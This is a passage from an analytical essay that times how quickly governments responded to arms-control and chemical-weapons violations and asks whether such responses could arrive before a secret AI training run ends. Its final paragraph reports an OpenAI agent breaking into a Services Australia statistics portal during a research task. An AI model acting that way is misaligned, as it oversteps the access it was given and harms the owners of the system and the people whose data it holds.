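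American officials were sceptical at first. On 8 August the acting secretary of state told Carter there was "no evidence" of a test site in the Kalahari (Christopher, 1977, *South African Nuclear Development*). The United States may already have had similar satellite images, according to the History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. If so, its analysts had missed what they showed, as they had with the first Sverdlovsk images.

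Within a week of Christopher's memo, American intelligence had confirmed a facility with many features of an underground test site. Officials still could not say for certain what it was or whether a test was imminent. A memorandum of 13 August (National Security Archive, 1977) advised acting immediately anyway, because officials did not expect better information soon and feared that delay would make a nuclear explosion more likely. They also wanted to act before an anti-apartheid conference opened in Lagos on 22 August, where other governments would raise the matter.

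In a cable to the French foreign minister, the State Department (1977) stressed that the United States and France were South Africa's most important suppliers of nuclear equipment and materials. *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* set out the American evidence on 19 August 1977. The American ambassador passed on President Carter's warning that an explosion would have "most serious consequences" for US relations with South Africa. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to develop or test nuclear explosives.

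That was 24 days after the Soviet satellite found the site. South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and abandoned the site. According to The Independent, its state arms company later confirmed that the government had stopped preparing for a test because international opinion had turned against it.

The weapons programme continued. The day before Carter's announcement, his national security adviser, Brzezinski (1977), had passed on an assessment in *Information Items* that South Africa would proceed through the stages of a weapons programme and eventually conduct a test. South Africa had also given up less than the announcement suggested, because the test planned for August was a "cold" one, whose depleted uranium core could not produce a nuclear explosion. South Africa's enrichment plant did not produce its first highly enriched uranium until January 1978.

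South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s and had begun a seventh. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* reports that American agencies had correctly judged in 1977 that outside pressure could delay a South African bomb but not prevent one. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons destroyed on 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and IAEA inspectors confirmed the dismantlement in 1993.

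The warning stopped the test within weeks, but the time to remedy was 12 years and 7 months. Measuring only to Carter's announcement would make this case one of the fastest successes in the history of non-proliferation, even though the country built its first usable bomb after that announcement.

### Taiwan's reactor, 1988

In January 1988 the CIA secretly brought Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and nuclear scientist in Taiwan's weapons programme, to the United States. Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme (ABC 17 News). The main weapons laboratory closed several days after Chang's arrival, according to the Taipei Times (2017). By March the Los Angeles Times had reported that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Taiwan also shut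 down its research reactor.

The response was quick only when measured from Chang's defection. According to the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, Chang said that the CIA first contacted him in 1982 and that he then met its officers every two or three months. Measured from 1982, the shutdown took about six years.

Even that understates the delay, because the CIA had already concluded in 1974 that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind", according to Taipei Times (1999). The United States confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In September 1976 Chiang, then prime minister, promised that Taiwan would not reprocess nuclear fuel, but it continued anyway. The dispute took about 14 years from the CIA's conclusion to the shutdown.

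The plutonium plant would have broken Taiwan's commitments to the United States. Taiwan had also ratified the NPT in 1970, but it is harder to say when its research violated the treaty, which was much less clear than its 1976 promise.

Taiwan had depended on the United States for its security throughout, so American leverage was not new in 1988. The new factors were a fuller inside account, a witness who was safely out of the country, and an inexperienced Taiwanese president who needed American support. They help explain why the programme ended for good, whereas the 1976 promise had changed little.

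### Libya's centrifuges, 2003

Libya clearly broke the NPT. It had had a safeguards agreement in force since July 1980, but it was secretly buying centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network.

In early October 2003 the German authorities and the shipping company worked with the United States to divert the *BBC China*, a ship bound for Libya. Investigators found several thousand centrifuge components on board, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*. On 19 December Libya announced that it would dismantle its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and allow immediate inspections, as the Wisconsin Project's *Libya’s Nuclear Update* (2004) describes.

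Libya announced the renunciation about 11 weeks after the seizure, but the process had begun earlier. According to SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological*, the head of Libyan intelligence had reportedly approached British intelligence in March 2003, nine months before the announcement, and offered to give up the weapons programmes.

American officials disagreed publicly about how much the seizure mattered. The Arms Control Association reports that a State Department spokesperson said it might have influenced Libya's decision to cooperate, while a senior intelligence official said it had not prompted the talks, which were already under way. Both statements can be true, because Libya was already negotiating but the seizure made it much harder to conceal the centrifuge programme from the people it was negotiating with. CIA and British officers made their first visit that October.

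Libya had other reasons to settle. It wanted to end the isolation brought on by the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in Iraq.

The IAEA made its formal finding against Libya after Libya had given in. According to the IAEA, ElBaradei reported to the Board on 20 February 2004 that Libya had failed to meet its safeguards obligations. In March the Board found Libya in noncompliance and informed the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. The Board's resolution also welcomed Libya's cooperation (United Nations, 2004).

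American teams had shipped most of the important nuclear equipment out of Libya by then, so the nuclear remedy was quick and lasting. A second consignment of centrifuge parts, which the agencies had missed when they stopped the *BBC China*, still reached Libya in March 2004, according to Business Recorder. Libya reported it promptly, but was less honest about its chemical weapons. After Muammar Qaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government declared munitions that he had hidden.

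### Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 to 2014

Syria had stockpiled chemical weapons for decades. It had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possessing or using them, so the stockpile broke no treaty. But Syria did belong to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use in war. Lawyers disagreed about whether the protocol covered a civil war, although most thought customary law banned chemical attacks in one anyway.

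President Obama said in August 2012 that using chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line". In June 2013 his administration concluded that Assad's forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, on a small scale. It responded by promising more help to Syrian rebels, and the attacks continued.

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll ranged from several hundred to more than 1,400. United Nations inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations. They took samples within days and confirmed on 16 September that the attackers had used sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible.

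Obama prepared to strike Syria, and American warships moved into position. The threat became less certain when the British Parliament voted against taking part on 29 August and Obama, two days later, asked Congress for authorisation, which it seemed likely to refuse. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said in answer to a reporter's question that Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, proposed the same day that Syria place the weapons under international control, and Syria accepted.

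Kerry and Lavrov agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September. Syria deposited its accession to the convention the same day, as the UN Security Council (2013) noted. On 27 September the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, adopted an accelerated schedule for destroying the stockpile. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the schedule that day in Resolution 2118. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission in Syria, which oversaw the work, lists the deadlines: inspections by 1 October, a declaration by 27 October, and elimination by 30 June 2014.

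| Date | Event | Time since Ghouta |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2013 | US–Russian framework; Syria accedes | 24 days |
| 27 September 2013 | Resolution 2118 | 37 days |
| 31 October 2013 | OPCW says declared production equipment is inoperable | 71 days |
| Early January 2014 | First chemicals leave Syria | About 4½ months |
| 23 June 2014 | Last declared chemicals leave Syria | 10 months |

Destroying the production equipment was the first measure that took something away from Syria, so time to action was 71 days from the Ghouta attack, and longer if counted from the first evidence of sarin earlier in 2013. Time to remedy was ten months for the stockpile that Syria declared, which inspectors and several navies had to remove from a country at war.

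Russia was central to this speed. It had protected Syria in the Security Council, but an American attack on its ally would have been worse for it than Syria's disarmament. Obama wanted to avoid a vote in Congress that he might lose. Once the two governments agreed, the formal bodies needed only 13 days, far less than they usually take when a permanent member objects.

The enforcement clause was much weaker than the schedule. According to Al-Bab's *Syria* (2013), the Council agreed to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply. Imposing them would in practice take another vote, which Russia could veto. In February 2017, Western governments proposed sanctions over chemical attacks, and Russia and China vetoed them.

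### What Syria kept, and the slower formal route

Doubts about Syria's declaration began almost immediately. In 2014 Syria belatedly disclosed a programme to make ricin, a plant poison. In May 2015 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found traces of sarin and another nerve agent, VX, at a military research site that Syria had not declared. Syrian forces also began using chlorine as a weapon. Syria could legally keep chlorine because it has many civilian uses. By 2021 the United States estimated that Assad's government had used chemical weapons at least 50 times since joining the convention, according to HSToday.

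On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in northern Syria. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the attack had come from. President Trump ordered the strike without asking Congress or the Security Council, and the ships that fired the missiles were already in the Mediterranean.

Time to action was therefore three days, but the damage to one air base was evidently not enough to deter Assad. Another chemical attack followed a year later at Douma, near Damascus, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three chemical weapons sites within a week.

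International institutions were still working on the spring 2017 chemical attacks in Syria four years later. A joint investigative body of the UN and the OPCW blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun in October 2017, but Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto there, gave the organisation its own authority to identify attackers. The first report under that authority, in April 2020, held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks with sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017.

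In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council asked Syria to correct its declaration and address the violations. Syria did not do so in the time allowed, Diplomat Magazine reports. A second report, on 12 April 2021, blamed Syria's air force for a chlorine attack at Saraqib in February 2018. On 21 April the OPCW's members adopted *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), which suspended some of Syria's rights. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to DW.

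It was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*). Syria could no longer vote, stand for election to the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It remained a member because the OPCW cannot expel members. The members could also have referred the case to the Security Council, but further sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*.

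The formal route took just over four years from the Ltamenah attacks. It produced a careful public record of who had carried them out, which the missile strike could not do. But losing Syria's vote in The Hague hurt Assad even less than losing part of an air base, and Syria's undeclared weapons work was still unresolved when he fell in December 2024.

### Quick promises and lasting remedies

| Case | What the conduct broke | Start of the clock | Early result | Lasting remedy |
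|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cienfuegos | Informal understanding | 18 September 1970 | Tender leaves after 22 days | Partial |
| Kalahari | Neither | 30 July 1977 | Promise not to test after 24 days | 12 years 7 months |
| Taiwan | Promises to the United States; arguably the NPT | 1974, or 1982 | Promise of 1976, not kept | About 14 years, or 6 |
| Libya | NPT | March 2003 at the latest | Renunciation after 9 months | About 1 year for the nuclear programme |
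| Syria, 2013 | Ban on use; possession was legal | 21 August 2013 | Framework after 24 days | 10 months for declared stock; open for the rest |

Whether a country had broken a formal agreement made little difference to how fast its case moved. South Africa had broken none and backed down in about three weeks, while Iran's much clearer safeguards violations took years to reach the Security Council. When Dobrynin asked whether the base violated the 1962 understanding, Kissinger called the question legalistic and reminded him that the United States had taken drastic action in 1962 without any prior agreement.

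Legal rules had more influence on what happened afterwards. Libya's safeguards agreement and Syria's accession gave inspectors a list of obligations to check. After the Kalahari warning, the United States had only South Africa's assurances. Eight months later, the interagency assessment *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* (National Security Archive) stated that officials were "still far from certain" what the country was doing.

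### What made a fast response possible

Several conditions recur in these cases, but each was also present in at least one case where the response was slow or failed:

| Condition | Where it accompanied speed | Where it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | Ghouta: samples confirmed sarin | Krasnoyarsk: nobody disputed the radar's existence, but it stood for more than six years |
| One or two deciders | Khan Shaykhun: one president ordered the strike | 9M729: the United States could act alone but took at least six years |
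| Leverage already in place | Kalahari: American and French nuclear supplies | Taiwan in the 1970s: dependence on the United States did not stop the programme |
| A credible threat | Ghouta: warships in position | Douma: Syria used chemical weapons a year after an American strike |
| A simple demand | Cienfuegos: remove the tender | Iran in 2006: it ignored a demand to suspend enrichment |
| An approaching deadline | Kalahari: a test seemed imminent | 9M729: Russia deployed the missile before any penalty |

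Clear evidence was not always necessary either. The United States issued warnings over Cienfuegos and the Kalahari while some of its officials were still unsure what the photographs showed. It could act despite that doubt because it was only issuing warnings, and a mistaken warning is much easier to undo than a mistaken air strike.

A credible threat seems to work best when the threatened government has an acceptable way to avoid an attack. The threat to Syria in 2013 was arguably less credible in September than in August, but it still worked because Russia had found terms that both sides preferred to a strike. Assad could keep power by handing over the declared stockpile. Iran also faced a credible threat of air strikes in spring 2025 if talks failed, but the talks produced no deal before the attack that June.

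The violator also needs a way to comply without being humiliated. Kissinger offered to call the Cienfuegos deployment a training exercise. He also told Dobrynin that the White House had publicly professed doubt about the base so that the Soviet Union could withdraw without a public confrontation. South Africa could deny that it had ever planned a nuclear test, and Libya could present its decision as voluntary. In the slower disputes, American officials often asked for more, and their demands were hard to accept. They wanted the Soviets to blow up the foundations at Krasnoyarsk, and Russia to admit to the 9M729 before they would discuss how it could return to compliance.

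The fastest concessions were fairly small. The Soviet Union moved a few ships, and South Africa gave up a test for which it had no bomb fuel. Syria surrendered a large stockpile but kept some of its chemical weapons capability and went on using chlorine. Taiwan and Libya gave up whole nuclear programmes, but that took longer and depended on a stronger incentive than relief from a warning. For Taiwan the incentive was American protection, and for Libya it was an end to isolation. This is only a pattern in a few cases, all chosen because someone has described them as fast, but it suggests that a government asking for a quick concession will usually get one that leaves much of the violator's programme intact.

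## What the cases show when they are timed in the same way

Across eleven disputes over formal agreements, the median time from the first indication of a violation to a costly response was two years. The median time to remedy was at least seven years and eight months, and six of the eleven violations still had no remedy when the count stopped.

The table lists those eleven disputes, then three in which the agreement was informal, absent or unclear. Intervals are in months, and a plus sign means "at least". The count for open cases stops on 1 December 2026, except for Syria's chemical weapons, where it stops at Assad's fall in December 2024. The table leaves out Iraq in 1991, because sanctions over Kuwait were already in force, and Romania, because its new government asked for the inspection.

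| Case | Start | First indication | Finding | First costly measure | Remedy | Detection lag | Time to action | Time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Mid-1970s | Oct 1979 (or 1975) | Mar 1980 | None | Apr 1992 at the earliest | 46–57 | 150+ | 150 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Several years before 1983 | Jul 1983 | Jan 1984 | Aug 1988 | May 1990 | Several years | 61 | 82 |
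| 9M729 missile | 2008 | 2011 (or 2008) | Jul 2014 | Dec 2017 | Open | About 36 | 71–83 | 179+ |
| Iran, first case | About 1985 | Aug 2002 | Sep 2005 | Dec 2006 | Open | About 204 | 52 | 291+ |
| Iran, second case | Early 2000s or before | 2019 | Jun 2025 | None | Open | 180+ | 86+ | 86+ |
| North Korea, plutonium | May 1992 | Mid-1992 | Apr 1993 | Jun 1994 | Open | 1–2 | 24 | 410+ |
| North Korea, enrichment | About late 2000 | Summer 2002 (or late 1990s) | Oct 2002 | Nov 2002 | Open | About 20 | 4 | 291+ |
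| Al Kibar | Apr–Aug 2001 | Mar 2007 (or 2005) | None before the strike | Sep 2007 | Sep 2007 (reactor), Aug 2026 (uranium) | 67–70 | 6 | 6, or 233 |
| Libya | Unknown | Mar 2003 at the latest | Mar 2004 | Oct 2003 | Mar 2004 | Unknown | 7 | 12 |
| Syria, Ghouta | Aug 2013 | Aug 2013 (or earlier that year) | Sep 2013 | Oct 2013 | Jun 2014 (declared stock) | 0 | 2 | 10, or 135+ |
| Syria, Khan Shaykhun | Apr 2017 | Apr 2017 | None before the strike | Apr 2017 | Open | 0 | 0.1 | 92+ |
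| *Cienfuegos* | Aug 1970 | Sep 1970 (or spring) | None | None | Oct 1970 (partial) | 1 | None | 0.7 |
| *Kalahari* | Unknown | Jul 1977 | None | None | Feb 1990 | Unknown | 151+ | 151 |
| *Taiwan* | Unclear | 1974 (or 1982) | None | None | Early 1988 | Unclear | None | 157–170, or 61–74 |

Some entries depend on judgement. Iran's second case is listed with no costly measure because the UN sanctions restored in September 2025 came from the 2015 deal, and the June 2025 air strikes hit plants Iran had declared. Counting either as one would put the time to action at about six years.

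The dates of the first indications are the least reliable, because governments rarely publish what their analysts knew. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of how American, British and West German intelligence judged two nuclear programmes, describes the public evidence as scarce. The surviving documents show that agencies could be wrong about how much warning they would get. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. India set off its first device in May 1974 without any such warning, although the committee had also said that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice.

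### The medians worked in full

With eleven cases, the median is the sixth value in order. The times to action are:

0.1, 2, 4, 6, 7, **24**, 52, 61, 71–83, 86+, 150+

The median of the eleven cases is 24 months, from the North Korean plutonium dispute. Two of the disputes have no end date because they never produced a costly measure. Dropping them would leave nine cases with a median of 7 months, making governments look more than three times as fast. An unfinished case can be included if it has already lasted longer than the median, because its final length can't change the median.

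The times to remedy are:

6, 10, 12, 82, 86+, **92+**, 150, 179+, 291+, 291+, 410+

Here the median is the sixth of eleven values, and that case was still unfinished at 92 months, so the median is at least 92 months. It could be much higher, because the unfinished cases at 86 and 92 months may turn out to last much longer. Dropping all six unfinished cases would give a misleading median of 12 months for the remaining five.

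Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which here estimates the share of violations still unresolved after each remedy. Four of the eleven violations had been remedied by month 82, which leaves 7/11, or 64 percent. The cases at 86 and 92 months then drop out of the count because their later outcomes are unknown. One of the five remaining cases was remedied at month 150, so the share falls to 7/11 × 4/5, or 51 percent. It never reaches half, so on this method the median time to remedy is longer than the period the data cover. The method assumes that the cases that dropped out would have been remedied at about the same rate as the rest.

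### Changing the start date and removing the strikes

These medians would mean little if they depended on one choice of date. The table below repeats the calculation under other assumptions.

| Version | Cases | Median time to action | Median time to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 11 | 24 | 92+ |
| Earliest possible first indication | 11 | 36–48 | 92+ |
| Clock starts at the finding | 11 | 14 | 85+ |
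| Without the two military strikes | 9 | 52 | 150+ |
| Partial remedies do not count | 11 | 24 | 150+ |

The second row uses the earlier dates, shown in brackets in the main table. The biggest change is to North Korea's enrichment programme, which goes from four months to three or four years and becomes the median. The third row counts Al Kibar, Libya and Khan Shaykhun as zero because governments had acted before any finding.

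The fourth row excludes Israel's strike on Al Kibar and the American strike after Khan Shaykhun, which more than doubles the time to action, to over four years. Replacing the strikes with the slower peaceful responses to those two violations gives the same result. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended Syria's rights about 49 months after Khan Shaykhun, and the Security Council never penalised Syria for the Al Kibar reactor.

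Nitze's test requires counting from the violation itself, which adds the time taken to detect it. Counted this way, the median time to a costly measure is at least 73 months, or about six years.

The median time to remedy is at least seven years in every version, and remedies are still slow when Cienfuegos, the Kalahari and Taiwan are added. The time to action is much less stable, ranging from 14 to 52 months even before counting the detection lag. Whether governments "usually respond within two years" therefore depends heavily on the starting date used and whether bombing counts.

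Libya also makes the main median for time to action uncertain. If Western agencies had good evidence of Libya's centrifuge purchases well before March 2003, that median could be as high as 52 months.

### Why eleven cases give no reliable probability

Five of the eleven violations met a costly response within a year, but these cases don't justify putting the chance at 45 percent for the next violation.

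Eleven cases are too few to estimate the median precisely. If they had been drawn at random from a large population of violations, the range from the third-shortest time to the ninth would contain the population's median about 93 percent of the time, and that range runs from 4 months to about 7 years. Adding just one case, Iraq in 1991, with a time to action of zero, would cut the median from 24 months to 15.5.

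The cases are also related. They involve only five governments, with three violations each by Syria and by the Soviet Union or its successor Russia. Iran's conduct since the 1980s can be counted as one violation or two. The outcome of one dispute can affect the next, because leaders who have seen a threat not carried out may take the next one less seriously.

Above all, this set of cases is biased toward long disputes. The cases are included because historians, journalists and officials wrote a great deal about them, and people write more about disputes that drag on.

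### The missile with a red box

Russia's RS-24 missile shows what such a list can miss. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, barred the United States and Russia from adding warheads to existing types of missile. Russia was replacing old multiple-warhead missiles with the single-warhead Topol-M and faced a steep fall in its total number of warheads. On 29 May 2007 it tested the RS-24, which carried several warheads and which Russia declared to be a new type. *Russia Tests Two New Missiles on the Same Day* (Sokov, 2007) reports that the test caused immediate controversy.

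A new type of missile had to differ substantially from the old one, but *Russia tested a new missile* (2007) observed that the RS-24 looked very much like a Topol-M in television footage. Podvig and Woolf call the two essentially identical. They think the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have.

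The two governments settled the matter in START's compliance commission on 5 December 2007, six months and a week after the test. The U.S. Government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Conversion Procedures and the Manner of Accountability* (2007) records the terms. The missile's launch canister would have a removable section at the front, painted red, and a four-digit number on its left side. Russia had converted a Topol-M test launcher by replacing cables and boxes of equipment, and would mark that launcher with paint so inspectors could recognise it. The United States agreed that these differences were enough.

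The United States never raised the missile as a formal compliance concern, let alone found it to be a violation, so a list of violations compiled from official accusations would not include it.

The RS-24 case is hard to classify, even with good dates. It could be a dispute that skilled negotiators ended in six months or, because Russia kept the missile and its extra warheads, a violation that nobody answered. Adding it to the eleven cases as a six-month response lowers the median time to action to 15.5 months, while counting it as an unanswered violation raises the median to 38 months. Podvig and Woolf lean towards the favourable reading and take the episode as proof that strict rules can be applied flexibly when both sides want to keep a treaty.

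Critics objected more strongly to a similar settlement under the INF Treaty. Russia had refused to let American inspectors use all their inspection rights on missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory, and the State Department concluded that this broke several provisions. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026) describes how an interim "policy arrangement" led to a permanent change, under which inspectors could take only selective images of a canister's contents. It argues that this in effect amended the treaty without the Senate's consent.

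### Violations that governments keep quiet about

The known cases leave out quiet settlements, and also some violations that governments hid because they didn't expect to stop them. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) models a powerful state that discovers another country's secret violation and must decide whether to reveal it. Disclosure can help organise punishment, but it can also persuade other countries that cheating is common, or frighten the violator's neighbours into cheating too. In the model, the state keeps quiet when it thinks the violation is irreversible and expects disclosure to lead others to cheat. Carnegie and Carson conclude from declassified documents on nuclear programmes that American leaders behaved this way.

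In another article, *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the same two researchers add the more familiar reason for silence, the need to protect intelligence sources.

Leaving out settlements like the RS-24 may make responses look slower than they were, but leaving out hidden violations makes them look faster, because a government that has decided to conceal a violation is unlikely to punish it soon. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the medians could be too high or too low.

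The list also favours American complaints. Podvig and Woolf acknowledge that they left out disputes raised by Moscow. Russia's complaint about armed drones, which Stefanovich dates to 2001, was still unsettled when the INF Treaty ended 18 years later. The United States denied any violation, but the table includes several disputed American complaints that Washington maintained were well founded.

### What larger datasets add

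Researchers can reduce the selection problem by fixing a rule before they choose cases. In the slides for an early version of their study, Carnegie and Carson (2014) included every case in which a state had a credible nuclear weapons programme after the norm against proliferation emerged, American intelligence had concluded that the programme existed, and the state had not openly demonstrated a weapon. This rule produced 13 cases. Using a similar rule to choose cases for measuring response times would greatly improve on the set used here, although it would still miss violations that intelligence agencies never found.

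Treaty data show that the timed cases are unusual. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, classifies 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight, and nearly 40 percent had none. Most of the violations in the main table broke agreements with inspectors or a compliance commission, so response times under the many weaker agreements could well be different. The classification covers how each agreement checks compliance, but not how long responses to breaches took.

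Datasets on attacks address the question more directly. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered attacking them. Including the attacks that did not happen lets researchers compare governments that struck with governments that held back. The paper found that states were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them in the way earlier writers had assumed.

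Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes more than a dozen attacks since 1941, most of them during wars that had already begun. He also lists close calls. India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. Fuhrmann gives more weight to cost than the statistical study does, because he thinks cost helped dissuade the United States from bombing facilities in China and North Korea.

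More recent data from Horschig's *Replication Data for* suggest that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes became more common between 1942 and 2023, though the dataset is small. Researchers writing for Georgia Tech found that at least four countries had captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists in nine national nuclear programmes. These datasets help explain why states use force, but they don't show how many months pass between the first evidence and the attack.

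### Could governments not move faster, or did they see no need to?

The slow responses have two competing explanations. Governments and international bodies may need years to agree on evidence, win votes and carry out a measure, however serious the violation. Or they may have taken years because the violations developed slowly and threatened little in the meantime. For AI, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a response window that starts at twelve months and shrinks. The difference between the two explanations matters here because a shorter window would make governments act faster only if they had been able to do so all along.

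If responses are slow mainly because institutions can't act faster, an institution would be slow whatever the stakes, and governments that can act alone would be much faster than those that need a vote. If responses are slow mainly because of a lack of urgency, the same institution would speed up when the danger is close, and governments would respond slowly to remote dangers even when nobody can block them.

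The Security Council's actions support the urgency explanation. The Council imposed no sanctions on North Korea for years, then imposed them five days after the country's first nuclear test. The IAEA Board also referred North Korea's plutonium case to the Council about a year after inspections began, but took three years from the first visit to Natanz to refer Iran's first case. The two bodies' formal procedures evidently did not require the longer delays.

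The delays in the two US–Russian disputes are even harder to attribute to institutions. The United States needed no vote to respond to the Krasnoyarsk radar or the 9M729, yet it took five years in one case and at least six in the other. The radar probably posed little military threat, and Podvig and Woolf point out that such treaties are normally designed to withstand a significant violation and still leave time for an adequate response. On this view, the United States was slow partly because the treaties allowed it to be. The research on attacks is consistent with this, since it finds that states resort to force when they feel highly threatened.

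The law nevertheless requires some delay. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the INF Treaty. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a four-month notice period is only at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that other researchers analysed, so most require longer. But six months is a small part of a six-year delay.

The failed cases are stronger evidence against the urgency explanation, which holds that governments simply move faster as a threat grows. The Soviet germ weapons programme was large and growing, and the United States imposed no penalty in twelve and a half years. Russia put the 9M729 into service a year before the first American measure. The danger from North Korea's plutonium was plain once the inspectors had left, but the Security Council waited for a test.

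The main obstacle for governments was a shortage of useful measures. A Soviet veto ruled out Security Council action on germ weapons, and withdrawing from the convention would have done Moscow little harm. Faster meetings would not have helped, so inability explains these cases better if it means that governments had no effective response than if it means that their procedures were slow.

In four of the eleven cases there was an obvious reason to hurry: a reactor about to start at Al Kibar, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two mass killings with sarin in Syria. All four led within seven months to a response that caused the violator a serious loss. The median for the other seven is 61 months. Urgency may not explain the whole difference, because it is easy to call a case urgent after someone has acted quickly on it, and because other things also made a fast response easier in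 these four. Two ended in air strikes, one depended on seizing a cargo, and in the fourth American warships were already in position. North Korea's enrichment programme also met such a response in four months without an equally close deadline, because the United States and its allies controlled fuel oil shipments that they could stop.

A fairer test would use urgent violations where the response depended on agreement among rival powers. The table has only two such cases, and they support opposite conclusions. Within 37 days of the Ghouta attack, Russia and the United States had agreed on terms and the Council had endorsed them. When North Korea restarted its plutonium programme, the major powers did not agree on sanctions until it had tested a bomb.

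## Whether a response could arrive during an AI training run

A response to a secret training run has to arrive before the violator gains its advantage from the run. This is Nitze's test with a much shorter window, which has to cover both the detection lag and the time to action. If the advantage comes when a 100-day run ends, and a rival first notices the run on day 30, the rival has less than 70 days to respond. Only one of the eleven historical disputes produced a costly response that quickly.

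### How long frontier runs last

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and data behind AI, lists training times for notable models up to July 2025. Six of those models took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and their runs lasted between 89 and 104 days. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 95 days. xAI's Grok 3 took 90, even though it needed about 17 times as much computation, because xAI had far more computing power to apply at once.

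Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, based on 38 large language models released after 2020. If run length grew at that rate from Grok 3's 90 days in February 2025, it would reach about 165 days by December 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and the six largest runs show no such growth.

Training runs also have a maximum worthwhile length, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. A very long run may therefore produce a worse model than a shorter one begun later. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post that compares this theory with past runs, finds their lengths consistent with most versions of the limit but little support for the theory's account of how developers decide.

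Three to nine months is a reasonable range for the length of a frontier training run in late 2026. This is close to the two to nine months Epoch AI assumed when it studied whether AI could keep growing until 2030.

### A 100-day run with 70 days left

In the worked example, two countries have agreed not to train models above a certain size, and one of them secretly starts a 100-day run. The other first sees signs of the run on day 30, which leaves 70 days to respond before it ends.

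The one historical response that fits is the American missile strike three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. The response to the Ghouta attack took 71 days and misses by one. The next fastest, the oil cut-off to North Korea, took about four months. Longer runs leave room for more of the responses:

| Length of run | Days left after day 30 | Costly response in time (of 11) | Remedy in time (of 11) |
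|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 70 | 1 | 0 |
| 165 days | 135 | 3 | 0 |
| 270 days | 240 | 5 | 1 |

The last column is closer to Nitze's test, because a measure that hurts the violator may not stop a training run, just as the strike after Khan Shaykhun didn't end Syria's chemical attacks. No government reversed a violation or cancelled its benefit within 70 days. The only remedy in the bottom row is Israel's destruction of the Al Kibar reactor.

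A private warning might persuade a government to halt a training run in time, since the warnings over Cienfuegos and the Kalahari brought concessions in just over three weeks. But a government that halts a run can keep the partly trained model and resume later, much as South Africa continued its weapons programme after the Kalahari warning.

The assumption that the run would be noticed on day 30 may be optimistic. Governments learned of the two sarin attacks immediately, but most of the other violations had gone on for more than a year before anyone had evidence of them.

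A recent incident that involved no treaty also shows how long it can take to discover and report what an AI system has done. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurer Medicare. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August. OpenAI notified the agency by email on 10 September, 83 or 84 days after the break-in, depending on the time zone.

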